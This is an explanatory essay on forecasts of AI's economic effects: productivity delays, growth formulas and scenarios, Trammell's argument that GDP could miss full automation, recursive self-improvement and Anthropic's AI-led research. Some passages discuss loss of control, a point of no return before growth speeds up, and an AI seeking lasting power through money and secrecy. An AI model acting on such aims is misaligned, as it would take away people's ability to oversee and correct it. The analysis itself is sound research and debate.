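Computers spread through American offices in the 1970s and 1980s, but productivity growth didn't pick up until the mid-1990s, and it slowed again about ten years later. Jones says electricity and computers each changed the economy over about 50 years. Productivity booms tend to start about twenty years after a breakthrough, when around half of businesses have adopted it, according to Goldman Sachs economists cited in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025).

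The "productivity J-curve", proposed by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, adds a measurement problem to this delay. Firms that adopt a new technology spend a lot on training staff, redesigning processes and building up data. These are investments, but statisticians count few of them as output. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. It assigns ten of them to redesign its work for two years, so output and measured productivity fall by 10 percent, although the ten are producing something valuable. Afterwards all 100 workers make 115 units a year. Statisticians record the rise of more than a quarter from the low point as productivity growth, though part of it is a return on the earlier investment. Measured productivity therefore dips and then climbs, forming a J shape on a chart.

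Syverson applied the idea to AI in Kent Clark Center's *AI and growth*, a poll of leading economists. He expects substantial gains, and thinks early figures will probably understate productivity growth and later ones overstate it. Weak early figures are therefore poor evidence about whether AI is changing how firms work, since the same dip would appear if firms had spent money adopting a useless technology.

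AI may spread faster than electric motors did, because people can use it through computers they already own and it can help firms reorganise by writing the software and training material. Past delays are good grounds for expecting AI to take years, but they come from too few technologies to show whether it will take five years or thirty.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest argument from such precedents in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to remain a tool that people can control and its effects to unfold over decades. The term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they put electricity and the internet in the same class.

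Some proponents of this view distinguish between inventing better AI methods, developing products, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. Each has its own speed limit. A new model that does well in tests may arrive months after its predecessor, but a product built on it has to be reliable in ordinary use, and firms then have to change jobs, contracts and habits. They expect adoption to be especially slow in medicine, criminal justice and other fields where mistakes do serious harm, because organisations need years of real-world experience with a system before they trust it. Self-driving cars fit this account. Several completed a long desert course in a 2005 contest held by DARPA, an American military research agency, but more than twenty years later people still do most of the world's driving.

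Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to power as to growth. They distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which is its ability to change the world around it. They argue that systems gain power mainly when people give them access and authority, and that people will do this step by step, after a system has proved itself where less is at stake. In their view, auditing, monitoring and limits on what a system can access can keep it under control even if its goals aren't perfectly aligned. They expect firms that deploy uncontrollable systems to suffer for it in the market or the courts.

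Yudkowsky also expects regulation and caution to hold back AI's economic effects, so he could agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about GDP for years while disagreeing completely about the danger. They disagree about whether the institutions that slow a hospital's purchase of AI would also slow a dangerous system.

### How one formula gives two answers

Economists who forecast AI's effects in numbers often use a formula that the economist Daron Acemoglu proposed in 2024:

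TFP gain = share of the economy exposed to AI × share of exposed tasks worth automating × cost saving × labour's share of costs

Acemoglu estimates a total gain of 0.66 percent over ten years. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use the same formula with different inputs and get 6.8 percent. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two sets of inputs.

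| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |
| TFP gain a year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

The tenfold gap comes from moderate differences in three inputs, which the formula multiplies together. Aghion and Bunel assume three times as much exposure as Acemoglu, about twice as much profitable automation and one and a half times the saving. Replacing only Acemoglu's exposure figure with theirs would give an estimate of about 2 percent over ten years.

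Even the higher estimate is less than 1 percentage point of extra growth a year. The formula suits small changes, because it values each saving at today's costs and adds the savings up. It leaves out new products and any speedup in research. Both estimates also use evidence available in 2024, when AI could do much less than it can now. They are best read as estimates of what AI of that generation would add if firms adopted it slowly, and they are a poor guide to the effects of AI that can do most work.

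Most published forecasts are closer to these figures than to 30 percent. Of the fourteen that Cunningham lists, all but two put the extra growth below 3 percentage points a year. The exceptions are Epoch's *GATE* model and a scenario by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which AI automates everything within twenty years. The difference comes mostly from the assumption of full automation, which most of the other twelve do not consider.

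### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and Jones, whose work falls at opposite ends of this debate, published a common framework with three colleagues in September 2026. It is a working paper of The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, and covers the United States until 2030. The five researchers do not assign probabilities to their scenarios. The inputs in the table come from the MIT Stone Center's comparison.

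| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |

In the extreme scenario, GDP is growing 15 percent a year by 2030, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Workers' share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. In all three scenarios, almost all of the change comes after 2027, so the scenarios would be hard to tell apart using figures for 2026, and those figures couldn't rule out the extreme one.

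The framework assumes an elasticity of 0.5, so it has bottlenecks too. It reaches 15 percent growth because the change is so fast. Spread evenly over the six years from 2024, a gain of 32 percent would add less than 5 percentage points to growth each year. Moll and Imas cite the scenarios in support of their view because only the extreme one reaches double digits. But how likely that scenario is depends on how quickly AI spreads, which is an input to the model.

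Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030, largely because they leave out rapid progress in robotics. Research in their model still depends on physical work, so the new ideas AI produces raise labour productivity by well under 1 percent. They say this is probably a lower bound. They also omit financial crises, weak demand and catastrophes, which could lower growth.

The researchers asked 10,980 American adults when AI would be able to do various tasks, how widely people would use it and how much it would help. Entering the median answers into the model gives a result close to the substantial scenario.

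### The survey of March 2026

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, the general public, and "superforecasters", who have a record of exceptionally accurate predictions. The median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow 2.5 percent a year. Standard forecasts from governments and private firms are 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run.

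Respondents also made forecasts for three scenarios of AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, shortens years of research to months or days, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory. AI counts as having an ability only if it can do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person. Karger and colleagues reminded respondents that regulation or social norms could still delay its use.

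Even in that scenario, the experts' forecast for growth rose only to around 4 percent by 2050, and the economists' to 3.5 percent. They expected a larger change in work, with the share of adults working or looking for work falling from 62 to 55 percent. On average, the economists gave moderate or rapid progress a 61 percent chance. Their reasons for expecting modest growth included past growth rates, slow adoption, an ageing population and infrastructure shortages.

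Most of the disagreement about growth among the experts surveyed was over what very capable AI would do to the economy. Differences over AI's capabilities account for only 5.2 percent of it, according to a thread on the survey quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). This contradicts Cunningham's earlier argument that people disagree about growth mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

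These forecasts are hard to reconcile with the growth models described earlier. If machines can do most physical and mental work as cheaply as people by 2030, 3.5 percent growth in 2050 would mean twenty years of bottlenecks, rules or weak demand had held back almost all of the potential gain. That is possible, but the survey doesn't show that respondents worked through how it would happen. Economists have good records of past growth but no experience of a technology like the one in the rapid scenario, so their median forecast may mostly reflect a habit of staying close to the trend. Their answers also varied much more in that scenario, and some of them may have given explosive growth a serious chance even though the median was 3.5 percent.

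### Slow growth and the order of events

The more slowly growth responds to AI, the more time there is for people to lose control first. Suppose the same AI could cause both events, but bottlenecks and reorganisation delay faster growth by 15 years, while the point of no return comes after only three. People would then lose control twelve years before growth sped up. Agreeing with Moll and Imas about growth is therefore no reason to disagree with Kokotajlo about which comes first.

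Growth of 4 to 5 percent would be a visible change in a rich country, but it would be a poor warning signal. The government in the earlier example, which waits for world growth of 6 percent before it applies its strictest rules, might never act if Moll and Imas are right.

Jones thinks bottlenecks could make AI's dangers come sooner relative to its benefits. According to the summary of Jones's paper, a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, so damaging a single link can do great harm. AI that is superhuman only at software could let someone attack the financial system or a virology laboratory while most of the economy still depended on people.

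In the bottleneck formula, suppose that tasks such as power and payments account for a tenth of costs and that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half. Making those tasks free would raise output by 11 percent, while cutting them to a tenth of their usual level would lower it by almost half. A single narrow ability could therefore do far more harm than good, and it could do that harm without first spreading through the economy.

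However, causing damage is easier than taking control. An AI or a group that wanted lasting power would need money, computing power, secrecy and the cooperation or defeat of many people. These are weak links too, since failing at one of them could end the attempt. Jones's argument therefore applies best to attacks and accidents, and it supports an early point of no return only if such damage is enough to take away people's ability to steer events.

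Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the example with the two delays because it assumes a much shorter delay for power than for growth. If people hand authority to AI as slowly as they reorganise their firms, both delays are long. Slow growth would then be a sign that people still had time to find and correct mistakes, and GDP would be a better guide to the danger than Kokotajlo thinks.

Narayanan and Kapoor's position is strongest for systems that many organisations must choose to adopt, such as AI that manages hospitals or courts. It is weaker where one organisation can act alone. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as training finishes, and an intelligence agency can use one against a rival without waiting for the rest of the economy to reorganise. Such uses could change who holds power even if adoption elsewhere and economic growth stayed as slow as Narayanan and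 Kapoor expect.

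## The view that GDP could miss the transformation

Narayanan and Kapoor treat slow growth as a sign that people still have time, which assumes that real GDP growth would speed up once AI began to transform the economy. The economist Philip Trammell, who reviewed growth models with Korinek, thinks this link is much weaker than most economists and AI forecasters assume. He argues that machines could take over all production and multiply the output of every existing good while real GDP grew no faster than it does today. This could happen without any measurement error because of how statisticians define real growth.

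### How statisticians calculate real growth

As in the earlier example of automated goods and everything else, real GDP growth is an average weighted by spending:

real GDP growth = (share of good 1 × growth of good 1) + (share of good 2 × growth of good 2) + …

Growth here means growth in quantity, and the shares add up to one.

The shares depend on prices, so statisticians must choose which year's prices to use. Until 1996 the United States valued everything at the prices of one base year, which it moved forward every five years. The Federal Reserve economist Karl Whelan (2000), in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*, calculated American growth in 1998 with several base years and got very different answers.

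| Prices used | Growth of American real GDP in 1998 |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 4.5% |
| 1990 | 6.5% |
| 1980 | 18.8% |
| 1970 | 37.4% |

The main reason is computers, which were so expensive in 1970 that the extra computing power of 1998 was worth an enormous sum at 1970 prices.

The United States replaced this method with chain-weighting, which calculates each year's growth using only the prices of that year and the year before. The San Francisco Fed's *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data* explains that statisticians turn these growth rates into a series by setting real GDP equal to GDP in current prices in a reference year, then applying the rates one after another.

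For each pair of years, the American formula measures growth once at the old prices and once at the new ones, multiplies the two results and takes the square root. *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021), an essay by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, gives a small example. An economy makes three units of apples and three of brass, at a dollar a unit. A new technique then cuts the price of brass to ten cents, and brass output rises to 15 units. At the old prices, total output triples from $6 to $18. At the new prices, it rises only from $3.30 to $4.50, or 1.36-fold. Chain-weighted growth is √(3 × 1.36), which is about 2.02-fold, or 102 percent.

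Now suppose that the price of brass keeps falling tenfold every year while its output rises fivefold. Chain-weighted growth is 102 percent in the first year, 67 percent in the second and 41 percent in the third. Growth slows because the price of brass falls faster than its output rises, so its share of spending drops from a half to a third and then to a fifth.

### Trammell's two-good economy

Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, uses this fading effect to build an economy in which full automation leads to slower growth. Everyone has the same preferences, and people consume whatever they produce straight away:

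utility = ln(quantity of good 1) + quantity of good 2

Because of the logarithm, an extra unit of good 1 is worth less the more of it people already have, while an extra unit of good 2 is always worth the same. When people have exactly one unit of good 1, they value a little more of either good equally.

At first only good 1 exists, and its output grows 2 percent a year. In year 0, when output reaches one unit, a technological advance fully automates production and makes good 2 possible.

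For the next 14 years, productivity in making both goods grows 30 percent a year, and the two goods cost the same. People already have as much of good 1 as they want at that price, so all the extra capacity goes into good 2. With continuous compounding, total output grows by a factor of e^(0.3 × 14), or about 67. By year 14, people have one unit of good 1 and about 66 of good 2.

After that, productivity in making good 1 grows 100 percent a year, while productivity in making good 2 stops growing. Whenever the output of good 1 doubles, its price halves, and so does the value of one more unit. People therefore have no reason to change how much they spend on each good, and good 1 stays at 1/67 of all spending. GDP growth is

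(1/67 × 100%) + (66/67 × 0%) ≈ 1.5% a year

This is lower than the 2 percent before automation. If nobody had invented good 2, GDP would have grown 100 percent a year. The table compares the two worlds ten years later.

| | With good 2 | Without good 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, years 0 to 14 | 30% | 30% |
| GDP growth after year 14 | 1.5% | 100% |
| Real GDP in year 24 (year 0 = 1) | About 77 | About 1.5 million |
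| Utility in year 24 (year 0 = 0) | About 76 | About 14 |

Everyone is far better off in the world with the lower GDP. In year 14, people without good 2 would have 67 units of good 1, but they would need more than 10^28 units to be as well off as people who had good 2.

The example proves that growth can be slow after full automation, but the transformation is still clearly visible in GDP. Growth jumps from 2 to 30 percent in year 0 and stays there for 14 years, and GDP becomes a poor measure of the transformation only after that.

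### Unmeasured goods and Baumol's cost disease

Critics of GDP usually complain that it leaves things out. It includes the value of cooking when a restaurant makes a meal but not when someone makes it at home. Free products also add little to GDP, though surveys like the GDP-B project's could measure their benefit by asking people how much money they would accept to give the products up.

The figures in Trammell's example are complete, so better surveys would not change them. People pay for both goods, and good 2 arrives at a price just high enough that nobody wants any yet, so its launch brings no unrecorded benefit.

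In a later essay, *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) traces the problem to preferences. Real GDP is a good measure of prosperity if everyone has the same tastes and divides their spending in the same proportions however rich they are (common and homothetic preferences, in economists' terms). In that case, a higher real GDP always means people are better off, and its level doesn't depend on which goods improved first. But people's preferences aren't like this. Trammell notes that Elon Musk spends a smaller share of his budget on basic calories than a starving person does.

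*When GDP Misleads*, a set of slides by Trammell and Jones (2026), gives a simpler example. Productivity in making food grows 5 percent a year. Then someone invents string quartets, and productivity in performing them grows only 1 percent a year. People can enjoy only so much food in a day, so they gradually move their spending to quartets, and GDP growth falls from 5 percent towards 1 percent. People are better off with the quartets, yet real GDP would eventually be far higher if nobody had invented them.

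In the 2026 essay, Trammell then supposes that people lose the quartets. They have exactly as much food as if quartets had never existed, but real GDP is lower, because it grew slowly while they had quartets and fell when they lost them. Two economies that produce identical things can therefore have different levels of real GDP if their histories differ.

The string quartet example is a case of Baumol's cost disease. If people don't readily replace one good with another, goods whose productivity grows slowly take up a growing share of spending and pull down average growth. People who expect this to limit AI's effect on growth usually point to work that only humans can do, as in the bottleneck arguments above. A common reply is that hardly any work is both impossible to automate and important enough to absorb most spending. This reply doesn't apply to Trammell's two-good example, where machines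 make everything. Growth slows there because the advance that automates the old goods also creates a new one, which people value highly and which later stops improving.

### Riedel's objection

Jess Riedel, a commenter on the 2025 post, thought the example was still basically Baumol's effect. Riedel kept the same preferences but removed both the invention and the automation. In this version, good 2 is available all along, and people start buying it only when they have enough of good 1.

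In an invented example, productivity grows 10 percent a year for good 1 and 1 percent a year for good 2. GDP grows 10 percent a year until people start buying good 2. Growth then falls to about 5.5 percent over the next 70 years and ends up close to 1 percent. If automation made productivity for both goods grow five times as fast, GDP growth would still end up at 5 percent, half the original rate. The slowdown comes from people's preferences, and automation only changes how soon it happens. Riedel concluded that the past is a reasonable guide to the future, since there is little reason to expect AI to arrive just when people are turning to goods with slow productivity growth.

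Trammell agreed that the two cases are the same if good 2 was always possible but too expensive to buy. He disagreed about the timing, arguing that technology able to automate everything would probably also lead to products that nobody was otherwise about to make, so faster productivity growth and new goods would arrive together. An economy growing 30 percent a year is also soon hundreds or thousands of times larger, so people have many chances along the way to shift towards goods that grow slowly.

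Riedel answered that automation normally means making more of something people could already make in small amounts. The only product Riedel could think of that required full automation was a human artist's painting of a fully automated economy. Trammell then changed the title of his post to mention new goods.

Riedel is right that the mechanism is old, so it gives no special reason to expect slow growth after automation. But Trammell's point about scale is hard to dismiss, because nobody knows what people a thousand times richer would want to buy. Still, Trammell told Riedel he would be surprised if new goods alone cancelled out the boost from automation, and that they could just as well add to growth if they improved faster than average.

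### Countries, decades and possible futures

Trammell points out in his 2026 essay that GDP's apparent success in practice doesn't show that a future with faster GDP growth would be better than one with slower growth. He accepts that people in high-GDP countries mostly live better than people in low-GDP ones, that boom years are better than recessions, and that in most places recent decades are better than those a century ago. These patterns make the earlier examples look like curiosities, but they are all comparisons within the one history that actually happened.

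He gives an example in which the two questions have opposite answers. An economy could invent a series of goods: food, which grows 5 percent a year, then string quartets, which grow at half that rate, then haircuts, at a third of it, and so on. Spending always ends up on the slowest-growing good. In the long run, a world that invents only food grows 5 percent a year, one that invents two goods grows 2.5 percent, and one that invents five grows 1 percent. People are better off in the worlds with more goods, even though those worlds grow more slowly. Yet within any one world, GDP would still appear to track prosperity, because richer countries have more of everything, good years beat bad ones, and living standards rise along with GDP.

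Trammell suggests two reasons why the real world might be somewhat like this. When researchers work on more goods, they have less time for each, so each improves more slowly. And where firms learn mainly by producing, they learn slowly about a new good while it is expensive and they make little of it. These reasons suggest that the pattern is possible, but they don't show that it is typical. Semiconductors, a newer good, grew much faster than most old ones.

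In his most extreme model, every good eventually becomes free, but GDP growth never changes. Digital copies of *The Canterbury Tales* are already free in this sense, since anyone can open as many as they want. If people spent all their money on copies of old stories, growth would have exploded long ago, but they spend it on new books, which are still scarce. In the model, the output of each good soars as it gets closer to becoming free. However, people can enjoy only so much of it, so their spending moves to other goods.

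The effects of faster growth and lower spending cancel exactly. A good that will be free in a hundredth of a unit of time grows about 7.5 times as fast as one that will be free in half a unit, but people spend about 7.5 times less on it, so both goods contribute equally to GDP growth. The unit of time can have any length, so the steady growth rate could be 2 percent a year.

Trammell tentatively guesses that something like this helps explain why growth in the leading economies has been so steady since it came to depend more on new kinds of goods than on a growing population. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2023) also starts from steady real GDP growth and proposes a theory in which the same number of new goods appears in each period. If these explanations are right, steady growth is not evidence that technology has improved at a steady pace.

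### Wentworth's argument about smooth curves

Wentworth similarly concluded in 2021 that real GDP mostly tracks the goods that technology has revolutionised least. He noticed that American real GDP had grown only about sixfold since 1960. Yet he estimated that his laptop, smartphone and internet connection would each have cost at least a hundred times an average person's yearly income in 1960, if anyone could have made them at all. He guessed that the price of a transistor had fallen a trillionfold since then, and called that guess conservative. At recent prices, all the transistors of 1960 are worth next to nothing, so the growth of electronics hardly counts towards real GDP growth.

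Wentworth writes that the smoothness of GDP is almost no evidence of how smoothly AI will advance. He was answering people who argue that progress in AI should be smooth because GDP has grown smoothly through several technological upheavals. Even after a huge jump in AI, he says, real GDP would look smooth, because statisticians would calculate it using prices from after the jump. Things that were still scarce, such as paintings by the old masters, would dominate the figures.

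Wentworth is right that a smooth total can hide a sudden change in one technology. But his claim about what would happen after a jump in AI is too strong, because it relies on valuing every year at recent prices. Chain-weighting uses the prices around each year, so a revolution counts heavily while the goods it affects still take a large share of spending, as in the first years of the brass example. Wentworth mentions that the United States uses chain-weighting and accepts that, under this method, fast growth in one sector raises total growth for a few years, but he thinks the long-run picture is much the same.

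A revolutionised good also doesn't have to lose its share of spending. If the price of brass fell fivefold each year while people bought five times as much, they would keep spending half their money on it, and it would add the same amount to growth every year.

Wentworth himself uses GDP as evidence about how broad progress has been. He thinks growth has slowed because rapid progress, which once reached almost every major industry, has recently been limited mostly to information technology. By the same reasoning, AI that transformed almost every industry should show up in GDP, unless people moved their spending to new goods that improved slowly.

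Trammell and Wentworth agree about most of this but disagree about using old prices. Wentworth recommends GDP at 1960 prices as a rough measure of how strange the present would look to someone from 1960, and hence of how strange the future might look to people today. Trammell replied that if someone invented a way to make caviar very cheaply and a car that ran on it, GDP at the old prices could grow enormously without the world looking strange. Whelan's figures support Trammell. At 1970 prices, US GDP grew 37 percent in 1998, but Americans did not experience the year that way.

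### Trammell's forecast

Trammell also takes very fast growth seriously. In the earlier model of machines that build machines, a higher rate of reproduction means faster growth. In the 2026 essay, Trammell looks for the highest possible rate and points to the octopus, which can multiply about 250,000-fold in a year. He treats this as a lower bound on what robots could eventually achieve, because an octopus egg must build a whole animal by itself, while robots could divide the work along a long supply chain. At a saving rate of 20 percent, the octopus rate implies that output grows about 50,000-fold a year, more than a million times today's growth rate.

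A second argument is that if machines could do everything people do but a hundred times as fast, they could fit the next thousand years of inventions and social change into ten. This argument doesn't depend on robots reproducing. Trammell finds it powerful but not conclusive, because some research has to happen in sequence and machines might take the economy in a different direction instead of just speeding it up.

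His forecast is extremely wide. If people automate everything, he expects growth to peak at somewhere between ten times and a trillion times today's rate, and gives that range only a 50 percent chance of containing the answer. By a peak he means a rate that lasts long enough for GDP to grow at least tenfold. He also sees about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply permanently limits GDP before growth has risen tenfold. It could be natural resources, beaches, historical artefacts, cleared flight paths for private jets, some parts of government, or human contact. His chance that growth never exceeds ten times today's rate is therefore

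1/3 + (2/3 × 1/4) = 1/2

where 1/4 is the chance that growth stays below that level even with full automation.

The chance that GDP misses the transformation is lower than these even odds, because the slower half of the forecast includes growth of 10 or 20 percent a year, which would be very easy to see. In 2025 Trammell thought it much more likely than not that sufficiently advanced AI would eventually push world growth above 10 percent. Goods in fixed supply also account for most of the slower half. The remaining sixth has to cover every other reason for slow growth after full automation, including regulation, slow adoption and new goods.

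GDP would still be misleading in some of the fixed-supply cases. If machines made almost everything nearly free, people might spend most of their money renting beaches, and GDP would grow slowly. Trammell notes that a government could make GDP grow explosively again by banning the rentals, but the ban would leave people worse off.

### How likely the effect is in practice

For GDP to miss the transformation from the start, people would have to move their spending to slow-growing goods very quickly. Suppose AI raises productivity by 30 percent a year for existing goods and by 1 percent for new ones. GDP growth then stays at 3 percent only if people spend about 93 percent of their money on the new goods. If they shifted their spending that far steadily over ten years, growth would fall gradually from 30 percent to 3 percent, and GDP would more than quadruple over the decade.

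Investment makes the transformation even harder to miss in GDP. The two-good example assumes that people consume everything immediately, but published GDP includes the machines that firms buy. If a fifth of spending went on robots and data centres, and firms built 50 percent more of these each year, this investment would add 10 percentage points to growth even if consumption didn't rise. GDP could miss a self-reproducing robot economy in this way only if robots became so cheap that firms spent very little on them.

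The effect is therefore more likely to shorten or weaken an acceleration in GDP than to prevent one. If GDP grew slowly years after AI had automated most work, technology could still be advancing quickly, but slow growth today more probably means that AI hasn't yet changed most production. The output of particular goods would also help to distinguish the two situations. If the output of robots and electricity were multiplying every year while GDP grew 2 percent, AI would clearly be having a substantial effect.

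Trammell wrote the 2025 post partly because people use forecasts of AI's effect on growth as a stand-in for forecasts of geopolitical disruption or existential risk. He now thinks growth is much less closely linked to either than he once did. He would still like governments to prepare laws that take effect when an economic measure crosses a threshold, such as a basic income that expands once owners of capital receive more than 80 percent of national income. A law triggered by growth above 6 percent would take effect in his two-good economy, where growth reaches 30 percent as soon as automation arrives, but never in his model where goods become free one after another and growth stays at 2 percent.

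## Whether AI changes power sooner than output

Trammell's examples mostly concern a world in which machines can do everything. In 2026 AI was very good at some kinds of office work but could hardly do most physical work. At this earlier stage, whether power or output changes first depends on which work AI takes over first, how long that takes to raise output, and how long it takes to give someone an advantage in security or politics.

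### AI research first or broad automation

Davidson and *AI 2027* both predict that AI will speed up AI research before it transforms most other work. Much of that research is software engineering, computers can check many of the results, and an AI company can use its newest system without having to persuade customers to adopt it. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, predicts that the automation of AI research will happen "almost entirely behind closed doors".

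It would also barely show up in GDP. Suppose the leading AI companies employ 10,000 researchers at a cost of $1 million each per year. The total would be $10 billion, or about 0.03 percent of the $31 trillion American economy. American statisticians value the research a company does for itself mainly by its cost, so twice as many discoveries for the same money would hardly change measured output. GDP would rise later, when the company sold better products and customers used them.

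In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that research and development has contributed less to past growth than people assume, so automating it would be worth less than automating ordinary work. They also think researchers do much more than abstract reasoning, so an AI that could replace them completely could also do much of everyone else's work. Its effects would then show up across the economy.

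Erdil and Barnett could be right that automating shops, offices and factories would be worth far more than automating AI research, but wrong about the order of events. AI research could still determine who has the most powerful systems. The order depends on how much AI can speed up its own development before it can do most other jobs. In *AI 2027*, a fictional company runs 200,000 copies of a superhuman coding system, yet its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI, because coding is just one part of research and each extra coder helps less than the last.

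### The strength of the feedback

Better AI speeds up research, and faster research produces better AI. In a note for METR (2026), the economists Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill point out that some people call any such feedback "recursive self-improvement", while others reserve the term for AI that improves itself without people. Cunningham and Whitfill prefer to ask how strong the feedback is.

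Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, answer this by multiplying together the effects at each step of the loop. A simple version has two steps:

strength of loop = research speedup from 1% better AI × improvement in AI from 1% more research

Suppose AI that is 1 percent better speeds up research by 0.8 percent, and 1 percent more research makes AI 0.5 percent better. The strength is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. An initial improvement of 10 percent leads to a further 4 percent, then 1.6 percent, and so on, for a total of about 17 percent. If the strength were 1.1, each improvement would be larger than the one before, and progress would keep accelerating without further help from people. The threshold is 1, as in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction.

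A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that the feedback loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, although it seems to be getting stronger. The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical, estimating in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times as strong as it is now to sustain itself. In the simple formula, this means the loop's current strength is 0.1 to 0.2, so a 10 percent improvement would become one of 11 to 12.5 percent.

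Both estimates are uncertain. Cunningham and Whitfill describe the numbers in their paper as a very loose first draft, and they are least sure how much advances in AI speed up the improvement of algorithms. An acceleration could also start and then run out of data, computing power or useful experiments. They don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

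It would be hard to tell when the loop had crossed the threshold. In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), AI research can become self-amplifying before anyone notices an acceleration. If each round's gain were 1.1 times the last and a round took six months, the gain per round would grow from 10 percent to only 16 percent in two and a half years. Progress can also be fast below the threshold, for instance because companies are buying more chips.

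### Evidence from inside Anthropic

Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic. In September 2026, the company reported that its AI system, Claude, "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

The increase in Claude's share of the work is striking, but it doesn't measure how much faster the work is going. If Claude leads a quarter of the projects and the others still wait for people or computing power, the next model may not arrive much sooner. Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace at that point. Its claim that Claude wrote 80 percent of the company's merged code in May has the same limitation, because writing code is only one step in making a better model.

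METR reached a stronger conclusion in November. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works for OpenAI, METR found that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speedup to AI, with substantial uncertainty (Salvaggio 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). By that estimate, Anthropic would have improved its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without the extra help from AI.

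That estimate deserves some caution. Anthropic commissioned the study and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors. As invertedpassion (2026) points out in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, the company was also about to sell shares to the public, so it had an interest in showing faster progress. Some critics attribute the faster progress to Anthropic's spending on computing power, which has grown even faster than its models' abilities. If so, the company could have doubled its pace while the feedback was still weak.

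Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow from broad ability because AI could improve much more at well-specified tasks, which have a clear score, than at most paid work. Research could then speed up while the economy hardly changed, but the new systems might also be less powerful outside research than people would expect from their scores.

An earlier METR test shows how hard real research could still be for AI. Volunteers had spent two years finding ways to train a small language model faster, and METR asked six AI models to improve on their work, with up to $10,000 to spend on each attempt. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 found an improvement of about 1.5 percent and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent, while two older models found no real improvement. METR estimated that human contributors had needed about $2,500 of work for each 1 percent, so $10,000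 of human work would have produced about 4 percent. That estimate is very uncertain, and newer models may do better.

Good evidence supports the research-first view's claim about which work AI takes over first. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, describes software engineering and machine learning as the fields that leading AI companies are automating first. It is still unclear whether this automation will lead to a self-sustaining acceleration. But if research stays twice as fast, a dangerous ability that would have taken four years to develop takes two, while hospitals and factories still take just as long to adopt new systems.

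Research can also speed up without people losing control of it. Hyperdimensional defends using AI to improve AI but opposes letting AI direct the development of its successors with little human oversight. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that full self-improvement has not arrived and isn't inevitable, but warns that it could make loss of control more likely.

### Growth from building data centres

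American GDP growth in 2026 was strong at times but within its normal range. The table gives the latest figures from *GDP Price Index* (2026), a list of releases from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, and from Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026). Each figure is how much the economy would grow in a year at that quarter's pace.

| Quarter | Growth at an annual rate |
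|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 0.5% |
| January–March 2026 | 2.5% |
| April–June 2026 | 2.2% |
| July–September 2026 | 4.3% |

Together these rates imply growth of about 2.4 percent over the year, although the bureau may since have revised the figure for late 2025. The 4.3 percent is a revision from 3.4 percent. Adding up incomes instead of spending gives 4.4 percent for the same quarter, according to The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026), so the strong reading isn't just an error in one set of data. But quarterly growth varies a lot. In its releases of early 2026, the bureau put growth at 4.4 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.5 percent in the fourth.

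AI contributed to the strong quarter mainly through investment. Business spending on equipment grew at an annual rate of 21.8 percent, and much of the increase in business investment was related to AI. This growth came from building data centres and doesn't depend on AI helping anyone produce more.

Imports cancel much of AI investment's effect on GDP. If an American company buys $1 billion of servers made in Asia, investment rises by $1 billion, but so do imports, which statisticians subtract from GDP, so American output doesn't change. Economists who treated imports differently reached very different conclusions about 2025. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026) reports estimates of the share of American growth that AI investment directly caused that year: 92 percent, 39 percent and, according to economists at Goldman Sachs, "basically zero".

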